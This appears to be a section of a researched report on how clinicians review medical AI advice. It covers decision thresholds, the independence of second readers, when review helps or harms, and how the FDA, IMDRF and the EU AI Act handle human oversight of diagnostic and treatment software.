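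Suppose a needless referral has a harm of 1 and a needed one has a benefit of 20. The threshold is 1/21, so a doctor should refer any patient whose chance of cancer is above 4.8%. If an operation has a harm of 30 for a healthy person and a net benefit of 70 for a sick one, the threshold is 30%. These values are invented, and only the ratio of H to B affects each threshold.

Suppose an AI reads the scans of 10,000 people, of whom 2% have cancer, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It flags 180 of the 200 people with cancer and 980 of the 9,800 without it. A flagged patient has a 15.5% chance of cancer, which is more than enough to justify a referral but only about half the chance needed to justify an operation. If all 1,160 have a biopsy with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, it will be positive for 171 people with cancer and about 20 without. The chance of cancer after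 a positive biopsy is about 90%.

The 30% threshold applies when no further test is available. When one is, Pauker and Kassirer use two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result. If the biopsy in this example does 1 unit of harm to everyone who has it, it is the best choice for any patient whose chance of cancer is between about 2% and 86%. A patient with a 60% chance is well above the 30% threshold, but she should still have the biopsy first, because it does little harm and could spare her the operation. If the biopsy did 10 units of harm, the range would shrink to about 16–59%.

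These thresholds depend on what the patient values, so neither the AI nor the doctor can work them out from a scan. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. A patient who minds the harms of this operation twice as much would have a threshold of 60% instead of 30%. They also point out that nobody can predict how much one patient will gain or suffer from a treatment, so B and H have to come from groups of earlier patients. Doctors' actual thresholds have often differed widely from those the original model recommends, which is one reason few doctors use it. The model is more useful for showing why the two decisions need different amounts of evidence than for giving an exact threshold for a particular patient.

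### Why agreement can be weak evidence

A hospital might ask a second doctor to confirm the AI's finding instead of arranging a biopsy. How much this helps depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. Multiplying the odds of disease before the result by this ratio gives the odds after it. For a positive biopsy in this example, the ratio is 95% divided by 2%, or 47.5.

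A radiologist who sees the AI's flag before she looks at the scan might agree with it for 96% of the patients who have cancer and 48% of those who do not. Her agreement would have a likelihood ratio of only 2, raising the chance of cancer from 15.5% to about 27%, still below the threshold for surgery. If she read the scans without seeing the flags, she might find 80% of the cancers and raise false alarms for 10% of the other patients, which would give her agreement a likelihood ratio of 8.

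| Evidence about the patient | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flag alone | 180 | 980 | 15.5% |
| Flag, and a radiologist who saw it agrees | 173 | 470 | 27% |
| Flag, and a radiologist who did not see it agrees | 144 | 98 | 60% |
| Flag and a positive biopsy | 171 | 20 | 90% |

*Illustrative figures for 10,000 people, of whom 200 have cancer.*

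Adding more reviewers does not solve the problem, because their independence matters more than their number. If two colleagues read the first radiologist's report and endorse it without forming their own view, the chance of cancer is still 27%. Two reviewers with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise it to 42% if their errors were unrelated. Accuracy also matters, and the biopsy is the strongest check in the table partly because it is a better test.

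Independent reading also has a disadvantage, because the radiologist who doesn't see the flags dismisses 36 of the 180 flagged cancers, while the one who sees them dismisses 7. A hospital that wants independent opinions therefore needs a rule for disagreements, such as a third reader or another test, so that one doctor's doubt doesn't end the investigation.

The best evidence on whether a second reader judges independently comes from human readers working without AI. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the mammograms of 1,119,191 women in England, each read by two people. For about a third of the women, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. Among women at their first screening whom the first reader wanted to recall, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it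 was hidden. If the first reader had not recalled the woman, hiding the decision made no difference.

An effect of five percentage points matters because all the screening centres sent disagreements to a third reader or a group, and a second reader who goes along with the first deprives the woman of that extra check. Among the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader worked independently and 20.6% when the second reader did not, while the share of all women with a detected cancer was about the same. Part of this difference probably came from the centres, since first readers also recalled fewer women when the computer hid their decisions from the second reader, although they had no earlier decision to follow.

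Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch screening study with no third reader. Sensitivity was 83% when the second reader worked independently and 76% otherwise, but more women without cancer had biopsies when the second reader worked independently.

Second opinions are often less independent than patients may assume. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, a study of skin pathology, notes that a consultant usually knows the first pathologist's diagnosis. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer specialists who avoided reporting minor disagreements to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. A doctor who contradicts an AI may also be contradicting the colleague who accepted its advice.

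### When review does more harm than good

Even an independent reviewer sometimes overturns good advice. Let p be the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, d the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong one, and f the chance that she overturns a right one. (In the formula for team accuracy, d is r, and f is 1 − c.) L1 is the loss she prevents by correcting a wrong recommendation, L2 is the loss she causes by overturning a right one, and k is the cost of the review itself, including any harm from the delay. Review is worthwhile when:

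(1 − p)·d·L1 > k + p·f·L2

In the intensive care simulation by Festor and colleagues, physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. If an AI were right 95% of the time and physicians behaved the same way, they would stop about 42 wrong recommendations and 276 right ones out of every 1,000. Even if the review took no time or money, it would be worthwhile only if L1 were at least about 6.6 times L2.

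This calculation simplifies the sepsis data by treating each dose as either right or wrong. If a physician replaces a safe dose with one that is just as good, L2 is close to zero. If she replaces an unsafe dose with another poor one, she has stopped the error without correcting it.

The value of d is also probably too high for ordinary practice, because the unsafe doses were so extreme. If physicians caught only 40% of more subtle errors and still stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, L1 would have to be about 14 times L2. Festor and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI's unusual advice could be better than standard care on average. A physician who stopped everything unfamiliar would then stop some of the AI's best recommendations.

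A hospital can partly control L2 by deciding what happens after a reviewer objects. The next table applies the simulation's values of d and f to the cancer example. Advice counts as right if the patient has cancer, and the review itself adds no loss.

| Advice under review | Share of advice that is right | If the reviewer objects | Harm prevented per 100 patients | Harm caused per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
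| Refer after an AI flag | 15.5% | The patient gets no referral | 70 | 90 |
| Operate after a positive biopsy | 90% | The surgeon cancels the operation | 250 | 1,830 |
| Operate after a positive biopsy | 90% | The team does another test, then decides | 250 | 50 |

*Illustrative units. The last row assumes that the extra test always gives the right answer and that the test and delay do 2 units of harm to a patient who needs the operation.*

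Although about 85% of the flags are false, a reviewer with these error rates would do slightly more harm than good by cancelling referrals, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary visit. The Swedish screening trial used a similar principle. Radiologists were to recall women with the highest-risk mammograms unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The same reviewer would do great harm if she could cancel operations on her own, because most patients with a positive biopsy have cancer. Her objections become valuable if they lead to another test, such as a second pathologist's independent reading of the tissue. A reviewer should therefore be able to delay an operation but usually not to cancel it.

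### When doing nothing causes the harm

The contrast between a correctable referral and an irreversible operation applies only to flagged patients. In the example, the AI clears 8,840 people, of whom 20 have cancer. Each person cleared has a 0.2% chance of cancer, far below the threshold for a referral, so the hospital would be right not to refer them. But missing a referral may cause irreversible harm to the 20 who have cancer.

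*Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a delay that began with a reassuring report. In 2015, a radiologist interpreted calcium deposits on a 43-year-old woman's mammogram as benign. Five years later, another radiologist noticed that the deposits had slowly increased and looked suspicious. A biopsy found ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, and the woman chose to have the breast removed. Nobody can tell whether an earlier biopsy would have allowed a smaller operation. The review uses the case to illustrate how radiologists can rely too heavily on earlier reports. An AI's all-clear could have the same effect.

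Checking every patient the AI clears would take about 440 readings for each missed cancer, even if the reader found them all. Rereading a random 5% would find only about one of the 20 missed cancers. Such a sample can show whether the software is getting worse, but it protects few patients. Finding the other 19 would depend on later scans, a lower threshold for flagging, or a doctor who takes a new symptom seriously despite the earlier result.

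A physician treating sepsis cannot wait a day for a committee, because the delay can be fatal, so the hospital has to do some of the checking beforehand. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards for a system that recommends sepsis treatment, to assess its safety before anyone used it on patients. A hospital could turn such hazards into limits that automatically stop an extreme dose. These limits would catch the kind of error that physicians in the simulation usually caught, and give physicians more time to look for less obvious errors.

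Declining surgery can also close off options. In an essay carried by NDTV, the physician Andrew Parsons describes a study that followed more than 82,000 men with early prostate cancer for 15 years. Fewer than 3 in 100 died of the cancer whether they chose treatment or monitoring, but it was about twice as likely to spread in men who chose monitoring. An AI that wrongly recommended monitoring could therefore do lasting harm, though treatment carried risks of incontinence and changes in sexual function.

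These men already have a certain diagnosis, so the probability of disease cannot settle the decision. Djulbegovic and colleagues use a different threshold in such cases, based on the risk of a bad outcome without treatment:

treat if risk without treatment > weight of harm × harm of treatment / share of bad outcomes prevented

Suppose, using invented figures, that surgery halves the risk of spread and leaves 10 men in 100 with lasting side effects. A man who considers the side effects as bad as spread should have surgery only if his risk of spread is above 20%. For a man who considers them half as bad, the threshold is 10%. Even if the AI accurately predicts a 15% risk for both men, the first should decline surgery and the second should have it.

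### Review of a more accurate AI

Reviewing an AI becomes harder to justify as it improves. If p rises from 0.95 to 0.99 and the reviewer's error rates stay the same, L1 has to be about 35 times L2 to justify review, instead of 6.6 times. Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors make a similar argument in their *JAMA* essay. According to Medical Economics, they compare medicine with chess, in which teams of people and computers once had an advantage but computers alone had overtaken the best teams by 2017. However, patients with the same disease may want different things, whereas everyone agrees on what counts as winning in chess.

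Even these authors do not apply the argument to all of medicine. According to the medical reference service epocrates, they think radiology still works best with people and AI together, because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians there. Medical Economics also reports that some recent studies still found that physicians did as well as or better than AI, including on cases with atypical features.

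An AI's average accuracy can also hide the cases where review is most useful. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested an AI on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but significantly worse in complex cases than in others. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas they would have chosen it 31.8% of the time by always following the AI.

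The physicians often improved weak advice rather than simply accepting or overturning it, a possibility the value-of-review formula leaves out. Another group, given less prescriptive advice, chose the best treatment in only 42.9% of decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues think a definite recommendation, even a wrong one, probably prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. A hospital should therefore estimate p separately for routine and complex cases before deciding to drop a review. An AI might need no routine check on simple cases but still need an experienced physician for the rest.

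### Who answers for the choice

Parsons and his fellow physician Adam Rodman argue that doctors should keep responsibility for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But many patients differ from those in the trials behind a guideline, because they have several illnesses or different goals, so a good doctor will often depart from the technically correct answer. Someone has to answer for that choice, and Parsons and Rodman think a doctor who must do so and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

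They add that this responsibility is real only if the doctor still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the result. A surgeon who signs a recommendation without thinking about it would not meet that standard. In *Tool or Teammate?*, Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues extend the argument to medical education. They recommend protecting some practice without AI to help future doctors keep the ability to reason for themselves.

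The claim that responsibility improves decisions is the weakest part of the case. In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling physicians that they were fully responsible barely changed their accuracy, though the physicians faced no real consequences. The mock-jury studies suggest that fear of blame could also lead a doctor to order an unnecessary biopsy. Toro-Tobon and his colleagues object to shifting responsibility for an AI's safety from its developers to doctors.

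These positions are compatible if responsibility is divided. A surgeon can be held responsible for judging whether an operation suits her patient, because she can examine him and ask what he wants. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for a calibration error that would show up only in thousands of records. The developer and the hospital can obtain those records, so that responsibility belongs with them.

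Supporters of graded autonomy would let an AI do more as evidence of its safety accumulates. In his Hindustan Times column, Rajiva Gupta proposes starting with low-risk administrative tasks and adding clinical ones only after testing and audits on local patients. His example is UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell a patient to seek help. In a 2023 trial that Medical Economics describes, patients using a voice-based AI reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose physicians adjusted the dose.

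Insulin suits this approach because patients can measure their blood sugar and change the next dose. Too large a dose can still be dangerous, so the limits matter. A surgeon cannot remove a lobe in small steps and check how the patient responds to each one.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Beyond the Exam* goes further and proposes red lines, decisions that must stay under human authority whatever an AI can do. People who favour graded autonomy could agree to keep surgeons in charge today, but they would expect good enough evidence to change the rule eventually. For elective surgery, evidence of accuracy would not be enough, because the right choice also depends on how the patient values the possible outcomes. An AI could ask the patient about that, but Parsons and Rodman would presumably reply that it still could not take responsibility for what followed.

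### Safeguards for five kinds of decision

The table below combines the evidence and calculations from this section and earlier ones. No trial has tested all these safeguards together.

| Decision | Main danger | Check before acting | Later protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative triage: the AI clears a patient or puts a scan low in the queue | Nobody looks for the missed disease | Set a low threshold for flagging, and have a clinician read scans from high-risk patients without seeing the AI's result | Reread a random sample, link results to later diagnoses, and tell patients which symptoms should bring them back |
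| Referral | Someone cancels a referral that the patient needed | One clinician reviews the flag and cancels only for a clear reason | The clinic takes its own history, and the hospital checks that the patient attended |
| Biopsy | The procedure causes harm, or the sample misses the disease | Confirm that the result could change treatment and that the patient accepts the risk | The pathologist records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's score, and the team repeats the scan or biopsy if the findings conflict |
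| Urgent treatment | A dangerous dose or a dangerous delay | Set dose limits in advance, and make one quick check for anything that would make the treatment unsafe | Monitor the patient closely, adjust the treatment, and get a senior opinion without stopping urgent care |
| Elective surgery | A needless operation, or a missed chance of cure | Confirm the diagnosis with evidence independent of the AI, preferably tissue, have the surgeon record a view before seeing the AI's advice, and discuss the alternatives with the patient | Review removed tissue, and follow up patients who did not have surgery |

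The surgical safeguards take the most time, but most elective patients can wait for them. They will not suit every operation, because a surgeon sometimes cannot get tissue safely beforehand. She then needs other evidence that the AI did not use, such as an earlier scan or a blood test. If the AI has already analysed all the available evidence, a unanimous meeting adds much less certainty than you might expect from the number of people who agree.

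Some treatments are urgent and irreversible. Doctors have to give a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke quickly, and it can cause permanent damage if the patient has a bleed in the brain. The team needs an independent reading of the scan within minutes, ideally from someone who has not seen the AI's result. A hospital with no radiologist on duty at night could have one elsewhere read these scans and let less urgent referrals wait until morning.

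## What regulators and professional proposals require

Regulators grade medical software by risk, mainly to decide how much a manufacturer must prove before selling it. Once a hospital is using the software, regulators rely heavily on clinicians. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The same article says that much medical AI is unregulated, including many risk scores developed by emergency departments and many general-purpose language models that doctors use in primary care.

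### The international risk matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts software into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), according to how serious the patient's situation is and how much the output contributes to the decision.

| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step | Output informs |
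|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

*Categories from IMDRF.*

Output informs a decision if it lists options or gathers facts without triggering action soon. It drives the next step if it guides the choice of test or treatment, as a risk score does. It treats or diagnoses if someone will act on it immediately or soon. A situation is critical if the disease threatens life or needs major treatment, and serious if the disease progresses moderately and is often curable without major treatment.

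A lung nodule score used to refer patients to a chest clinic belongs in IMDRF category III because it drives the next step in managing a life-threatening disease. IMDRF puts a similar tool, a bowel cancer risk score for high-risk people, in the same category. Software that advises a surgeon to remove part of the lung would also be in category III, or in category IV if its output determined the decision. If it only listed surgery among several options, it would be in category II, below the referral tool.

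The matrix therefore does little to separate a correctable decision from an irreversible one. IMDRF mentions irreversible consequences, but it means those of a disease that doctors treat too late. It also mentions avoiding unnecessary procedures, such as biopsies. Yet it assigns category II to software that builds a three-dimensional picture of the lungs to guide chest surgery, because the operation is not normally urgent.

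IMDRF assumes that users can detect wrong recommendations when they have time to think. The experiments give this assumption limited support, since physicians in the Lahore trial had time to check the advice and still missed errors. IMDRF lists the user's ability to detect errors among the factors that affect patient safety, but does not use it to determine the software's category.

The matrix is not binding on any country. In a 2025 supplement, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, IMDRF asks manufacturers to describe their software more fully, including who will use it and at what point in care its output arrives. The supplement does not change the four categories.

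### When American software escapes device rules

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption. The FDA revised it on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
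- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It lets her review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The first condition keeps nearly all the imaging AI in the experiments under regulation, even if a radiologist could easily check its output. A language model that reads a typed history might be exempt. Software that meets all four conditions can reach hospitals without the FDA reviewing its accuracy, so the clinician's check partly replaces the agency's.

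For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what information the software needs, how it works, what data they used to build it and how well it performed in testing. The software should also point out missing patient information. In one FDA example, developers trained a program on 100,000 cases from 10 sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The program fails the condition because clinicians cannot see which details from the record it uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or what most influenced the recommendation.

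The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for this condition. It considers the bias worse in urgent situations, when clinicians have too little time to weigh other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot qualify. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke can avoid device regulation, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours cannot. The agency gives examples like this one but does not define "time-critical."

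*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aerospace institute. Newer medical experiments would have supported the general concern much better. The claim about urgency is less secure because the evidence on time pressure is mixed.

The January revision also relaxed a 2022 rule that software had to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA now does not intend to enforce its device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), Covington, another law firm, does not regard the revision as a fundamental shift towards deregulation. But a doctor who sees only one recommendation has no alternatives on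 the screen to compare it with, and the FDA does not ask developers to show that doctors will look for others.

Several of the FDA's examples concern surgery:

| Software | IMDRF category | FDA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a nodule on a chest scan, leading to a referral | III | Regulates it, because it analyses an image |
| Advises whether to refer a patient with chronic back pain to a spine surgeon | I or II | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
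| Lists treatments for heart failure, including surgery | II | Not a device |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications after a lung transplant | II or III | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | III or IV | Regulates it, because it supports an urgent decision |

*The categories apply IMDRF's definitions to each example. The FDA's position on the second, third and fourth assumes that the software meets its other conditions.*

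Under FDA guidance, whether software that advises clinicians is regulated depends on how urgent the decision is. The FDA regulates software that advises on referring a patient whose back pain follows an accident and may need immediate treatment. Software that helps a team decide on a lung transplant can escape regulation because the team does not have to decide within hours, even though a transplant is about as irreversible as a treatment can be. This distinction makes sense only if clinicians use the extra time to gather evidence that does not come from the software, which the guidance cannot ensure.

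### What two systems may do alone

The FDA has also authorised a few systems to act without a clinician reviewing each result. In April 2018, it authorised IDx-DR, the retinopathy software in that year's trial of 900 people, for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. If the software detects more than mild disease in photographs of the eyes, its output is an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the instruction is to screen again in 12 months, and the software does not choose a treatment in either case.

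A specialist examines everyone the software refers, but nobody rechecks the patients it clears. At the sensitivity found in the trial, about 13 of every 100 patients with the disease would be told they could wait a year.

UpDoc, the insulin system, works within limits that a clinician sets for each patient. According to the FDA's decision summary, adults with type 2 diabetes record their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and medication by voice or text, and receive dosing instructions. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets, the rule for adjusting the dose, and how the system should respond to non-emergency episodes of high or low blood sugar. UpDoc is available only on prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it. The FDA posted the clearance in December 2025, and the company announced the product in June 2026 (HLTH,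 *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management*, 2026). The company described it as the first cleared system of its kind with language models that talk to patients.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor sets a starting dose of 10 units, an increase of 2 units every three days while the patient's morning blood sugar is too high, and a maximum of 40. Reaching the maximum would take 15 increases over 45 days. If the patient's meter gave falsely high readings, the dose could keep rising until it stopped at 40 units, which could still be too much for someone who needs 20. The doctor's most important check comes when she sets these limits, before the system has given any advice.

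Regulators disagree on how urgent insulin dosing is. IMDRF puts a mealtime insulin calculator in category II because diabetes does not normally require time-critical treatment. In its guidance, the FDA classes an almost identical calculator as a device, partly because it considers the decision time-critical.

### The European Union's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI. This includes AI medical devices that need an independent body's approval before sale. Under Article 14, manufacturers must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can:

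- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The EU AI Act places duties on hospitals as "deployers", its term for organisations that use AI under their own authority. Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* explains that they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, adds that these people must have the technical means to adapt or switch off the system when a patient may be at risk. Hospitals must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system's performance, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

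The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs is short for diagnostic AI. The Swedish screening trial counted interval cancers over two years, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not find out what the software had shown on the mammograms of most women with these cancers. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which gives hospitals a reason to keep logs longer.

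*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies the duties to a system that reads prostate scans and clears some patients itself. A radiologist reads any scan the system is uncertain about. Staff must also be able to send a radiologist any scan that is poor in quality or seems inconsistent with the result, and should record why. This gives staff a practical way to intervene, but only if they notice the problem, and few people will look closely at a scan the software has already cleared.

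Knowing about automation bias is also a weak defence against it, as the results from Lahore's AI-trained physicians suggest. The compliance guide recommends dashboards that explain the AI's output, but explanations did little to help clinicians in Jabbour's experiment. The Act has a stronger safeguard for AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as a face, but nothing similar for AI that recommends an operation. Two people must generally verify a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it.

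The EU's separate Medical Device Regulation has no explicit requirement for human oversight, but it classifies software partly by the risk of irreversible harm. Under Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if decisions based on it could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible decline. A higher class brings closer scrutiny before sale but doesn't specify how surgeons should check the software's advice about individual patients.

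The AI Act's duties for medical devices do not apply yet. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed removing most AI medical devices from the Act's scope. Hogan Lovells reports that the European Parliament and the Council agreed to simplify the AI rules on 7 May 2026 without adopting that proposal, so manufacturers should still expect to follow both the AI Act and EU medical device law. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the resulting amendments took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices.

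### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI law like the EU's AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic software in Great Britain under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which contain no counterpart to Article 14 of the AI Act. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. A manufacturer that sells the same product in Great Britain and the EU may include the override and stop functions that the EU requires, but the AI Act does not require British hospitals to train and authorise the people who use them.

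### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

A law can put a clinician in charge of an AI without giving her a realistic chance of catching its errors. In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen propose four conditions for oversight that protects patients. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge its recommendations and a practical ability to intervene. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to plan for these conditions from a system's purchase to its retirement.

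Each condition has failed in earlier studies and incidents. The doctors who classified heart sounds lacked knowledge because the only accuracy figure they had was out of date. A clinical officer at Penda Health who saw an alert as the patient left for the pharmacy had too little time to act on it. Fear of a malpractice claim can weaken a doctor's authority even when hospital policy allows her to override the AI. When the surveillance system in the heart unit froze, the staff on duty could not restart it.

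Meeting all four conditions may still not be enough. The Lahore physicians nearly met them. They had training, time and complete freedom to reject ChatGPT's advice, but nobody had told them how often these particular recommendations were wrong.

An earlier proposal, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), requires an overseer to have self-control and suitable intentions, as well as power over the system and access to the relevant facts. A radiologist at the end of a night shift may lack self-control, and a doctor whose main aim is to avoid blame may lack suitable intentions. Hospitals can change night shifts, but doctors' intentions are much harder to assess.

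Some critics think this approach asks too much of clinicians. Abulibdeh et al. (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that a human in the loop offers more symbolic reassurance than protection. One reason they give is that a single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. Even a doctor who met all four conditions would have trouble seeing such a pattern when reviewing one patient at a time.

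In an article summarised by The Regulatory Review, W. Nicholson Price argues that regulators should test AI with as little clinician oversight as possible, so that a system is safe even where medical expertise is scarce. Experts would then audit random samples of its work. As long as clinicians remain involved, he would give them clear and limited tasks. His plan would help small hospitals that cannot afford their own testing, and it suits a task like retinal screening, where later examinations can show whether the software was right. It is less suitable for elective surgery, because an audit of accuracy does not cover what the patient wanted.

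### Whether anyone has to prove that the check works

None of these rules sets a minimum share of the AI's errors that clinicians must catch. The FDA's fourth condition is that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation, and the agency says only that developers may sometimes need to test usability. Article 14 requires a system that people can override, and hospitals must appoint competent people to do so. A manufacturer and a hospital could comply even if those people accepted nearly every wrong recommendation.

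When the FDA regulates diagnostic software as a device, it can ask for studies that compare clinicians' accuracy with and without the software. These studies are useful, but an overall accuracy figure does not show how many of the software's mistakes the clinicians corrected.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a more direct test. Before introducing an AI, a hospital would measure how its staff respond when the system gives wrong advice and when it withholds advice. It would also decide who verifies the output, who can override it and who is told about disagreements. If staff corrected 60 of 100 wrong recommendations on old cases, the true correction rate would probably be between about 50% and 70%, or a wider range if a few people made most of the decisions. Staff would also need to see correct recommendations, so that the hospital could count how many they overturned, and to judge similar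 cases without AI. A large hospital could afford this test, and a manufacturer could run it once for many small hospitals. Staff who know about the test may be more alert than usual, so the result would be closer to their best performance than to their typical performance.

Few of the rules tie the strength of the clinician's check to whether the decision is reversible. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) proposes that protection should increase with the AI's authority and the potential harm, and also depend on reversibility, urgency and the patient's capacity to decide. Patients would have the right to know where AI is used in their care, to question its recommendation, to have a person review it, and to decline AI where a reasonable alternative exists. A patient considering elective surgery usually has time to use these rights, and her questions might prompt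 the surgeon to reconsider AI advice he had accepted.

Yu does not say how to weigh these factors, and they can conflict, as when a treatment is both urgent and irreversible. A workable rule would have to specify which checks staff may skip when they do not have time for all of them.
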